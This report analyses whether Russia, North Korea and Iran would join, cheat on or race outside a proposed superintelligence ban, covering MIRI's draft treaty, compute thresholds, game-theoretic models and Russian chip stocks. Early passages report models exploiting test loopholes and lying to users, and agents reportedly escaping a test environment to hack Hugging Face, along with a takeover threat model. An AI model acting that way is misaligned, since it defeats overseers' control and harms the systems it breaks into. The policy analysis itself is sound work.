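# Russia, North Korea and Iran as potential holdouts from a superintelligence ban

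## The proposed ban and the three states that might refuse it

A superintelligence is an AI system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but several of the largest AI companies are trying, and some researchers want governments to stop them through an international agreement, called a halt or a ban. Proposals usually depend on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and on other states following them. Russia, North Korea and Iran are the doubtful cases because each might decline to join, join and cheat, or continue development while others hold back. As of December 2026, no ban is in force and no government has announced negotiations on one.

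### Why some researchers want a halt

AI developers train their systems by adjusting hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing out how the systems should behave. Nobody can then inspect those numbers and say with confidence what a system is aiming at. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, bases its case on this problem. Scher and colleagues note that current models already exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. A far more capable system with the same faults could permanently take control from people, who might not survive. They also expect AI systems to take over AI research at some point, which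 could shorten the final stage before superintelligence to months or a few years, so they want the halt to come before anyone builds systems able to do that research.

The argument's proponents concede that it has a weakness. They rely on expert opinion instead of trying to prove that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) is too hard to solve in time. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% risk far exceeds what nuclear regulators tolerate.

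A second dispute concerns how long a halt would have to last. AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. The MIRI researchers doubt this because an early system may be too weak to solve the problem and a stronger one may already be dangerous. They want a halt that could last decades, and they acknowledge its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI and the end of the American lead. A government that does not believe in the danger would see only those drawbacks.

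The Straits Times reports in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that AI agents from the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models. These incidents are evidence that developers struggle to contain the systems they have now, but they do not settle whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

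### Counting operations and chips

Washington and Beijing would not trust each other's promises to halt, so each would need a way to verify compliance. Because software is hard to monitor, the proposals focus on hardware.

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. They estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the running time in seconds. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training.

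Training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips, and very few firms can make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses to do so. Inspectors who monitor these few firms can count new chips as they are made. Finding existing chips is harder, and MIRI would give that task to intelligence services and police, who would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

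### The MIRI draft

MIRI's technical governance team published its draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and no official standing.

The United States and China would be the first parties and would make up the Executive Council. The Council would decide unanimously, so each would have a veto. It would approve short-notice inspections, set budgets and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, test models and keep the technical definitions current. Other states could join later. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might admit some that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but they don't guarantee any of them a seat. Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council, but by joining it would submit to a body where it had none.

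Parties would accept these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run, wait for approval and accept monitoring; the Technical Body can pause it |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Prohibited |
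| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

The Strict Threshold is low by current standards. Two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Some thirty models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 by that year. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The MIRI researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what size a training run becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could fail irreversibly.

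Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. At half their peak speed, they perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about two weeks to reach the Monitored Threshold and roughly four years to reach the Strict Threshold. Under this limit, a developer with one small unregistered cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need years to train a prohibited model.

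That wait shortens every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, close to the bottom of the monitored range. A single discovery can cut the requirement faster. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken over time, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and techniques for spreading one training run over scattered sites. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, is still allowed.

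Enforcing this part would be harder than counting chips, because ideas don't use electricity that inspectors could measure. The MIRI researchers think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them. They also say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

The most important part of the agreement for states outside it is Article I, which MIRI modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Parties promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards it. They don't have to enforce the ban against non-parties, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The coalition would begin by denying non-parties AI chips and the equipment to make them. It could also take protective actions against a project that was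 heading for superintelligence, escalating from sanctions to disabling the hardware. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to every country, and that a determined American and Chinese coalition could suppress whoever stayed out.

Under MIRI's proposal, a party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must cooperate with the Council and the Technical Body as they make sure it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government that wants to keep the option of pursuing superintelligence may find it simpler never to join.

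### Why Russia, North Korea and Iran

All three governments treat the American-led order as hostile to them and have drawn closer to one another in opposing it. North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia in its war against Ukraine, and Iran has supplied Russia with drones. All three would be more reluctant to join an agreement led by Washington, though Chinese co-leadership might reduce that reluctance.

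The United States and its allies have also kept all three under heavy sanctions for years, which shuts them out of the ordinary market for advanced AI chips. The MIRI researchers name economic sanctions as the standard tool for reluctant states, but the threat is weaker against a state already under sanctions because it has less left to lose.

None of the three states has an AI company at the frontier. That could make signing easy, since they would give up little by renouncing something they cannot yet do. It could also make refusing attractive, because a halt would stop the leading developers, and a state that kept working could narrow the gap or at least benefit from the safety created by other countries' restraint. How much a weak industry could gain depends more on its access to chips than on the state's intentions.

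Writers on security often call states like these "revisionist", meaning that they want to overturn the existing distribution of power or the rules that go with it. The word is contested, since Russian officials say they are defending the UN Charter against American overreach, and much of North Korea's behaviour looks like an effort to keep the ruling family in power rather than to reshape the world. The label also doesn't match this group of potential holdouts. The first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy called Iran and North Korea rogue states and applied "revisionist" to Russia and China, but nearly every proposal for a halt has China as a co-leader.

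The three states also differ greatly in power. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. North Korea has a small nuclear arsenal and a very poor economy. Iran has oil and a much larger population than North Korea, but no known nuclear weapon. Diplomacy in November 2026 reflected the difference between Russia, which took part in negotiations, and Iran, which was a subject of discussion. In Shenzhen, China, the Russian, American and Chinese leaders issued a joint declaration in which they agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. On the same day, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that they shared an interest in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to *Trump, Xi signal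 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China now have a forum called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It covers AI in general, not just superintelligence. The name comes from the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence.

US and Chinese officials held a first conversation on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House announced that the Dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that, through the Dialogue, the two governments would warn each other directly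 of serious AI incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state agency Sputnik carried his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the two sides would advance the Dialogue at Shenzhen, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. If officials also held a separate session, neither government seems to have publicised it. The one concrete result was an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent disclosed it on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The rivalry continued. Trump's summary on 20 November was "Whoever wins SI wins." Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department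 had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent insisted afterwards that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

MIRI imagines the two governments reaching a halt in stages. They would first renounce AI attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and give notice of major training runs, and only later bargain over limits. An incident channel fits the second stage. The governments are not yet bargaining over limits, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in late November for Congress to ban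 superintelligence.

A wider group of governments has asked for milder measures, which do not include a halt. On 21 September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission urged companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also urged governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, is among the signatories, but the United States, China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are not. Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

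France followed on 9 November with a Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

No government has put forward a superintelligence ban for signature, so Russia, North Korea and Iran have never had to accept or refuse one. Any forecast of their answer has to be inferred from the chips they hold, their officials' statements about limits on AI, and their behavior under other treaties.

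## Refusing, cheating and free-riding

Whether a state signs a halt matters less than what it does afterwards. Members and holdouts have five options between them.

### Five courses a state can take

| Course | What the state does | Party to the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Joins and keeps the rules | Yes |
| Cheat covertly | Joins and secretly breaks the rules | Yes |
| Free-ride | Enjoys the safety others pay for without accepting the limits itself | No |
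| Spoil | Obstructs the agreement or its enforcement without building superintelligence itself | Either |
| Race | Stays out, or leaves, in order to build superintelligence | No |

A state can move from one course to another. A free-rider that acquires a large stock of chips may start racing to build superintelligence, and a covert cheater may leave the ban once inspectors catch it. Borderline cases are also harder to classify.

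A government can go from complying to cheating by choosing not to look for violations. If a private group in a member state secretly trains a model above the Monitored Threshold, the state has complied if its authorities didn't know and shut the project down once they found out, but it has cheated if they kept their inspectors away on purpose. Other members would see much the same facts in both cases.

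Some cheating would matter little. A party that secretly trained a model for a month on one permitted cluster of 16 H100s would break the approval rule, but the model would probably be weaker than those anyone can already download.

The hardest case is a non-party that hosts foreign researchers but builds nothing itself. MIRI worries about this because few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved abroad could give a host country disproportionate ability. Its draft would forbid parties and their citizens to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere, but it would not bind a state that never signed. How to classify the host depends on the research and what the government means to do with it. If the researchers work on medical diagnosis, the host is a free-rider. If they find ways to train general-purpose models with less compute, it is a spoiler, even if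 it owns no chips, because their findings would weaken the compute limits everywhere. If the government means to use those findings in its own superintelligence project, it is a racer. The coalition might not know which of these was happening, and the host government might not yet have decided what to do with the research.

A state can also undermine a ban without meaning to. Suppose Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against a third country's AI project because it objects to sanctions in general. The veto would still obstruct enforcement, so Russia would be a spoiler by effect. Racing, by contrast, depends on intent. A non-party that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a chatbot in its own language would exceed the Strict Threshold without seeking superintelligence, and the coalition would have to judge whether the project called for protective actions. A government that expected the coalition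 to treat it as a racer regardless of its intent would have less reason not to race.

### Treaties without an enforcer

No court or police force can make these governments keep a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated this as the defining feature of treaties about a shared resource. Such a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and keeping the rules than by doing otherwise, given how the others will respond. Barrett built two models. In one, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders are determined together. In the other, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little beyond what those countries would have done anyway.

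Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* separates three problems that other writers had treated as one. Compliance means keeping the rules a country has accepted, and participation means accepting them in the first place. Free-riding can persist even when every country has joined and complied, because governments may agree only to rules so weak that nobody minds them. Treaties have an excellent compliance record, and Barrett noted that some scholars attribute it to such weak rules.

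He considered participation more basic than compliance. A state that gives proper notice can leave a treaty and is then no longer bound by it, so if nothing deters states from staying out, it hardly matters how strictly the members police each other. He also argued that solving participation solves compliance. The worst thing a cheater can credibly do is behave as it would have outside the treaty, so a punishment severe enough to deter states from staying out will also deter members from cheating.

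That argument works for a halt only if the coalition notices the cheating. A state that refuses to join draws attention from the first day, but one that joins and cheats might keep its project hidden while getting the benefits of membership, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters. Where inspections are weak, cheating could serve a state better than refusing to join.

Proposals for limits on AI differ over how easily a member may leave. MIRI would require twelve months' notice and keep a state subject to protective actions after it withdrew. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice after extraordinary events, mainly because a non-signatory might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. It would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended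 it by two years. A state worried about outsiders would sign more readily if it could leave quickly, but a short notice period also makes it easier for a member to leave in order to race.

Barrett pointed out that larger violations need stiffer penalties, which also hurt the punishers more and are therefore less credible. He concluded that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains. Barrett (2008) later wrote in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

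A more hopeful result from game theory is that the threat of future retaliation can sustain almost any level of cooperation if players are patient and expect to keep meeting. Barrett objected that this assumes governments cannot renegotiate after a breach, when in practice they do. Once he allowed for renegotiation, full cooperation could fail with as few as three countries. Whoever won a race to superintelligence might also leave nobody able to retaliate, so punishment would have to come before the project succeeded.

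A halt has one advantage over the fisheries and marine pollution cases that Barrett discusses, because members who believed that a country racing to build superintelligence could kill everyone would have good reason to stop it, even at great harm to themselves. The credibility of their threats and their willingness to fund enforcement year after year would depend on how firmly they held that belief.

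Barrett also distinguished free-riders from countries that have no interest in what a treaty protects. A government that saw no danger in superintelligence would see no benefit in a halt. It is still a free-rider in the table above, because a halt would make it safer whatever it believed. But Barrett considered sanctions acceptable only against free-riders, and such a government could say with some justification that it had never asked for the benefit.

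### What kind of good a halt is

Safety from superintelligence is a public good, because if one country has it, all do, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Economists usually treat the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but the smallest contribution determines the supply of a *weakest-link* good, and the largest determines the supply of a *best-shot* good.

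Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives polio eradication as an example of a weakest-link good, because one country that lets the disease circulate undoes the work of the others. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission is enough.

Free-riding should be rarest with weakest-link goods, where a country that contributes less gets less of the good itself, and most common with best-shot goods, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction on people who moved one after another in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

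Barrett's book puts non-proliferation and nuclear test bans in a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods whose supply depends on countries not doing something. A halt clearly belongs there. AI Impacts (2016), a research project that applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence, used the category slightly differently, for a promise by leading states not to seize the benefits for themselves. It classed the technical work of making superintelligence safe as a best-shot problem.

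The term "mutual restraint" does not specify how many states must take part in a halt. Let X be the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous and a(i) the level that state i reaches. The world's safety margin is the smallest value of X − a(i) across all states, which is a weakest-link formula. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that X is 100 and that the United States has stopped at 60 and China at 55. An outsider that can't get past 30 leaves the margin at 40 whether it signs or not. An outsider that can reach 110 could lower the margin to −10 by itself.

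A halt is a weakest-link good among the states able to build the dangerous system, because a single holdout can undo it for everyone. Other states add nothing directly by holding back. "Free-rider" is the wrong term for an outsider that can build the system, because by racing it would destroy the safety it was supposed to be enjoying. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic study of two competing firms, similarly assumes that risk depends only on the leader's technology, however close behind the rival is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

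As algorithms improve, a country that others could safely ignore in one decade might be able to wreck the halt in the next.

The reassuring laboratory result about weakest-link goods doesn't fully apply to a superintelligence ban. The experiment's participants were deciding how much to contribute to a shared good, whereas a country racing to build superintelligence expects to gain privately by breaking the ban.

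Unlike restraint, enforcement is close to a best-shot good, because one sufficiently capable state could shut down a racer's project. Barrett puts stopping a disease outbreak at its source in the best-shot category. Most members would have an incentive to leave enforcement to Washington or Beijing. MIRI sees a related problem in monitoring, which is expensive, especially for small countries early on, and may discourage them from joining. Free-riding could thus be as much of a problem inside the coalition as outside it.

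### A simple model of the decision to race

Whether an able outsider would actually race is a separate matter from whether it could. Let p be the chance that its project produces a superintelligence and q the chance that the system then escapes control. V is the value of the prize if the government keeps control and L is the loss if it doesn't. S is the cost of whatever punishment it expects for trying. The government races if

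p[(1 − q)V − qL] > S

The term in square brackets is the average value of succeeding, with the prize and the disaster each weighted by its probability. Multiplying by p accounts for the chance that the project fails.

This example uses V = 100, L = 1,000 and S = 5. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The table shows the left-hand side, which must exceed 5 for racing to be worthwhile.

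| | q = 0.02 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| p = 0.30 | 23.4 | 13.5 | −3.0 |

If the risk of losing control is 2%, a government with a 1% chance of success should not race and one with a 30% chance should, with the threshold at about 6.4%. If the risk is 10%, no government should race, because the value of success is negative and a better chance of succeeding makes racing worse.

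The tipping point for q is V / (V + L), or about 9% with these numbers. It is higher when the disaster is less bad compared with the prize. If the government considers the loss only twice as bad as the prize is good, it will accept any risk of losing control below about 33%, provided that its chance of success is high enough for the expected gain to outweigh the punishment.

S is the punishment a government expects. A threat to inflict damage worth 50 adds only 5 to S if the government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the coalition will detect the violation and carry out the threat. The other quantities are also the government's beliefs, and a ruler with flattering advisers may get them badly wrong.

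The formula also leaves out what other states are doing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. The size of that harm, C, is measured relative to a prize worth 1. Both states pause when C is very high, and both race when C is low and they are nearly level. When C is in between and the gap between the states is wide, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, a case the paper calls Subversion.

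In the paper's model, the further behind a state is, the worse the catastrophe has to be before it will pause. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the stronger side is fairly sure to win (σ = 0.1), a state level with its rival will pause alongside it once C, the severity of the catastrophe, exceeds about 1.6. A state very far behind will do so only once C exceeds about 4.2. This suggests that weak states may be harder to persuade to pause.

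The model contains no punishment, however, and adding one nearly reverses its conclusion. Suppose C is 2 and the gap is 0.5, so the laggard has a 0.7% chance of winning if both sides pause. Racing raises that to 2.9%, but the laggard's net gain, after subtracting the risk of catastrophe, is less than 1% of the value of the prize. On the scale used earlier, that gain is about 0.9, compared with a punishment of 5. A small punishment is therefore enough to deter a state with almost no chance of winning.

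Pausing in that model is milder than a real halt, because a state that pauses can still win. The model was also designed with superpowers in mind. North Korea would be an extreme case of the model's laggard, and it is uncertain whether the results apply to it.

### Do weak states gain from others' restraint?

MIRI reports a common objection to its plan, that countries won't give up their lead only to see less cautious ones overtake them. The objection assumes that weak states have strong incentives to exploit others' restraint. They have such incentives only if a halt lets them catch up, they expect to control what they build, and they discount the danger.

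Catching up is the easiest of these to defend. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. In one equilibrium, the leader stops some distance above the safe level and waits, while the follower develops at full speed until it draws level or safety knowledge catches up with the leader. In the model, the follower adds no danger while it remains behind.

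But the follower in that model can move as fast as the leader, and non-parties couldn't do that under MIRI's draft. Their existing chips would wear out without new ones to replace them, and researchers in the coalition could no longer publish banned work for them to copy. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years. They don't say who that would be, and they note that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. A laggard that reached the halted frontier would be level with the leaders, and to win the prize it would have to go further with no one left to imitate.

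Secrecy could help a holdout. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time before releasing it, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This applies more to a capable covert cheater than to a country short of chips.

Control is a weaker premise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes safety harder because speed leaves less room for cautious development and deployment. A sanctioned state working in secret, with few chips and the prospect of sabotage, would be under more time pressure than a company in California, so its q ought to be higher than the leaders'. With Roussel's 15% for q and L = 1,000, the formula gives success a value of −65. To go ahead, such a government would have to be unaware of the risk or believe that its own engineers were unusually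 good.

The remaining question is whether it discounts the danger, as some developers do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all tasks) in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A ruler who expects a foreign attack or an uprising may also think he has little left to lose, which means a smaller L in the formula.

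But scepticism about the danger usually comes with scepticism about the technology. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not worry about losing control of it, but it will not expect to gain much by building it either, so V and p shrink along with q. The greater danger is a government that believes in the power but not the risk. Companies racing towards superintelligence today show that something close to this is possible, even among people who publicly concede the risk.

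A state therefore has a strong incentive to race only if it is fairly capable and holds a fairly specific set of beliefs. The weakest states are the least likely to have that incentive, unless they expect almost no punishment. Even a tiny chance of success can then make racing look worthwhile.

### What a laggard gains from a freeze

The argument about exploiting restraint also overlooks that, without a halt, the leaders continue and laggards fall further behind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the claim that powerful AI could let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour. They consider that this may prove technically impossible, but argue that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American development as a severe enough threat. A government with such fears would gain a good deal from a halt,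 since its most powerful rivals would stop.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk to the player who chose it, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind led participants to choose it, not just their appetite for risk. The participants weren't governments and bore their risks individually, so this is weak evidence about states. Still, a freeze by the leaders would remove much of the fear of falling behind.

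The payoff model can include this. Let H be what the state would lose if the halt collapsed and b the chance that its own racing would cause the collapse. Then racing pays only if

p[(1 − q)V − qL] > S + bH

Earlier, a state with p = 0.3 and q = 0.02 had a clear reason to race, because 23.4 exceeded 5. If H is 40 and b is one half, the right-hand side rises to 25 and the reason disappears. It is realistic to fear that the halt would collapse. MIRI expects that members with their own hardware might abandon the halt and join the race if they weren't sure of stopping a rogue project. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that thinks its rival is probably a type that never stops will not stop either, and disaster follows with certainty. The paper models two equal firms, so the result is only suggestive for a small outsider, but an outsider's reputation for never stopping could damage a halt even if its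 project was hopeless.

A freeze also has a drawback for countries that are behind in AI, because they would stay behind. Under MIRI's draft, the leaders would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips. A government that resents the present order might object to preserving it for decades.

Every state gets H whether or not it signs. A laggard that values the halt therefore has a reason not to break it, but that doesn't give it a reason to accept foreign inspectors or a limit on its own research. Signing becomes worthwhile only if refusing would put the halt at risk or bring the laggard some other loss. If the United States and China could maintain the halt without it, a government might want the halt to succeed and still hold out for payment.

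## AI chips and AI industries in Russia, North Korea and Iran

Russia probably has a few thousand H100-equivalents, and its companies develop large language models with strong state backing. The only North Korean hardware that outsiders know about is a few types of old chips in university laboratories. Iran's computing power is even harder to estimate. All three countries are far behind the United States and China, where a single company can own more AI chips than all of Russia.

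### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

A chip count means little without the type of chip. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. Its last column gives the number of chips that would match 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

| Chip | Released | Operations per second | H100-equivalents | Number that matches 16 H100s |
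|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 × 10^12 | 1 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 × 10^12 | 0.31 | 51 |
| RTX A4000 | 2021 | 19 × 10^12 | 0.019 | 830 |
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 21 × 10^12 | 0.021 | 750 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 15 × 10^12 | 0.015 | 1,070 |

These figures overstate the weaker cards' usefulness for training large models. A large model has to be split across many chips, which constantly exchange results during training. The RTX 2070 is a gaming card with a tenth of an H100's memory and no comparably fast link to other chips, so 1,070 of them would train a large model much more slowly than 16 H100s. They would also draw about 190 kilowatts, compared with 11 for the H100s.

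### How many chips Russia has

Most AI computing runs on GPUs (graphics processing units). www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (March 2025) reported that Russian data centres had about 10,000 of them. Executives at two Russian telecoms groups, Rostelecom and MTS, expected the country to need 70,000 by 2030. Both groups rent out computing power, so they benefit if the government treats the shortage as urgent.

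The total has no breakdown by type of chip, which greatly affects how much computing power it represents. Ten thousand A100s would be equivalent to about 3,100 H100s, while the same number of A4000s, which are cards for office workstations, would be equivalent to only about 190. The A100 and H100 were the most popular chips for AI, according to www1.ru, but a survey of Russian companies cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) found that the A4000 was the most widely used.

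Russia's prewar supercomputers narrow the range. In November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest computers included three machines owned by Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and Christofari Neo, owned by Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development. All four used Nvidia A100s. Together they reached about 62 × 10^15 operations per second on the ranking's test, which uses a higher precision than AI training does. An A100 in such a machine contributes roughly 13.5 × 10^12, so the four contained about 4,600 A100s, or 1,400 H100-equivalents.

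If those machines still run and the count of 10,000 includes them, the other 5,400 GPUs would add between about 100 H100-equivalents, if they were all A4000s, and 5,400, if they were all H100s. Russia's total would then be between 1,500 and 6,800. The true figure in March 2025 could have been higher if the industry counted only commercial data centres and left out universities and the armed forces.

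The stock has probably grown since then, but it is unclear by how much. bne IntelliNews reported that Russian companies' use of cloud GPUs rose by 507% year on year in the first half of 2026. Cloud providers could have met part of that demand by renting out idle cards, so the number of chips in Russia may have grown by less. Sanctions also limit supply. A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, republished by To Vima, found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, though trade data miss chips that smugglers declare as something else.

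Even the highest estimate for Russia is small by international standards. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Colossus 1, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed, so the cluster equals 200,000 H100s in speed. Russia's estimated total, spread over many sites, is 1% to 3% of that. If Russia met its 2030 target entirely with H100s, it would have about a third of Colossus 1's computing power. JUPITER, a German research machine, has 23,536 chips about as fast as the H100, more than three times the highest Russian estimate.

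China is harder to compare because its companies use both Nvidia and domestic chips. In 2021, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. This gave it roughly as much computing power as all of Russia's data centres may have had in 2025, and Chinese technology companies have since built much larger clusters. China's own AI chips do not seem to reach Russia in quantity. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks who owns the world's AI chips, assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

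Kirill Chernovol (2026), a Russian economist at the Gaidar Institute, gives a more favorable comparison. He accepts that the United States and China have a duopoly in generative AI, but he considers Russia a secondary AI power, level with Singapore and Japan in the number of AI clusters its cloud providers operate. This measure counts a cluster of 50 chips the same as one of 50,000, so it indicates how many providers offer the service but very little about how large a model anyone could train.

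### Factories and electricity

Russia cannot replace the missing imports from its own factories. Before the war, Russian engineers designed two families of server processors, Elbrus and Baikal, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips were stranded in Taiwan, and Chinese manufacturers have been unwilling to take over production because they fear American sanctions. Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors, so even a full supply would do little for AI training.

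Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, To Vima reported. Manufacturing generations are named in nanometres, and those with smaller numbers fit more transistors on a chip and use less energy per operation. TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011, and American manufacturers are now moving to 2. Nvidia's last 28-nanometre data-centre cards, from 2015, performed about 7 × 10^12 operations per second, less than 1% of an H100's speed. A modern design would be faster on the same process, but Russia would probably still need dozens of such chips to replace one H100.

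Power is a smaller obstacle. In April 2024 Russian data centres had grid connections for about 2.6 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the country's generating capacity, according to The Russia Program. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 70,000 of them would need only about 100 megawatts. Suitable sites are scarcer, and banks complained in late 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years. But one site of that size could hold more than 40,000 H100s, several times as many GPUs as the whole country had.

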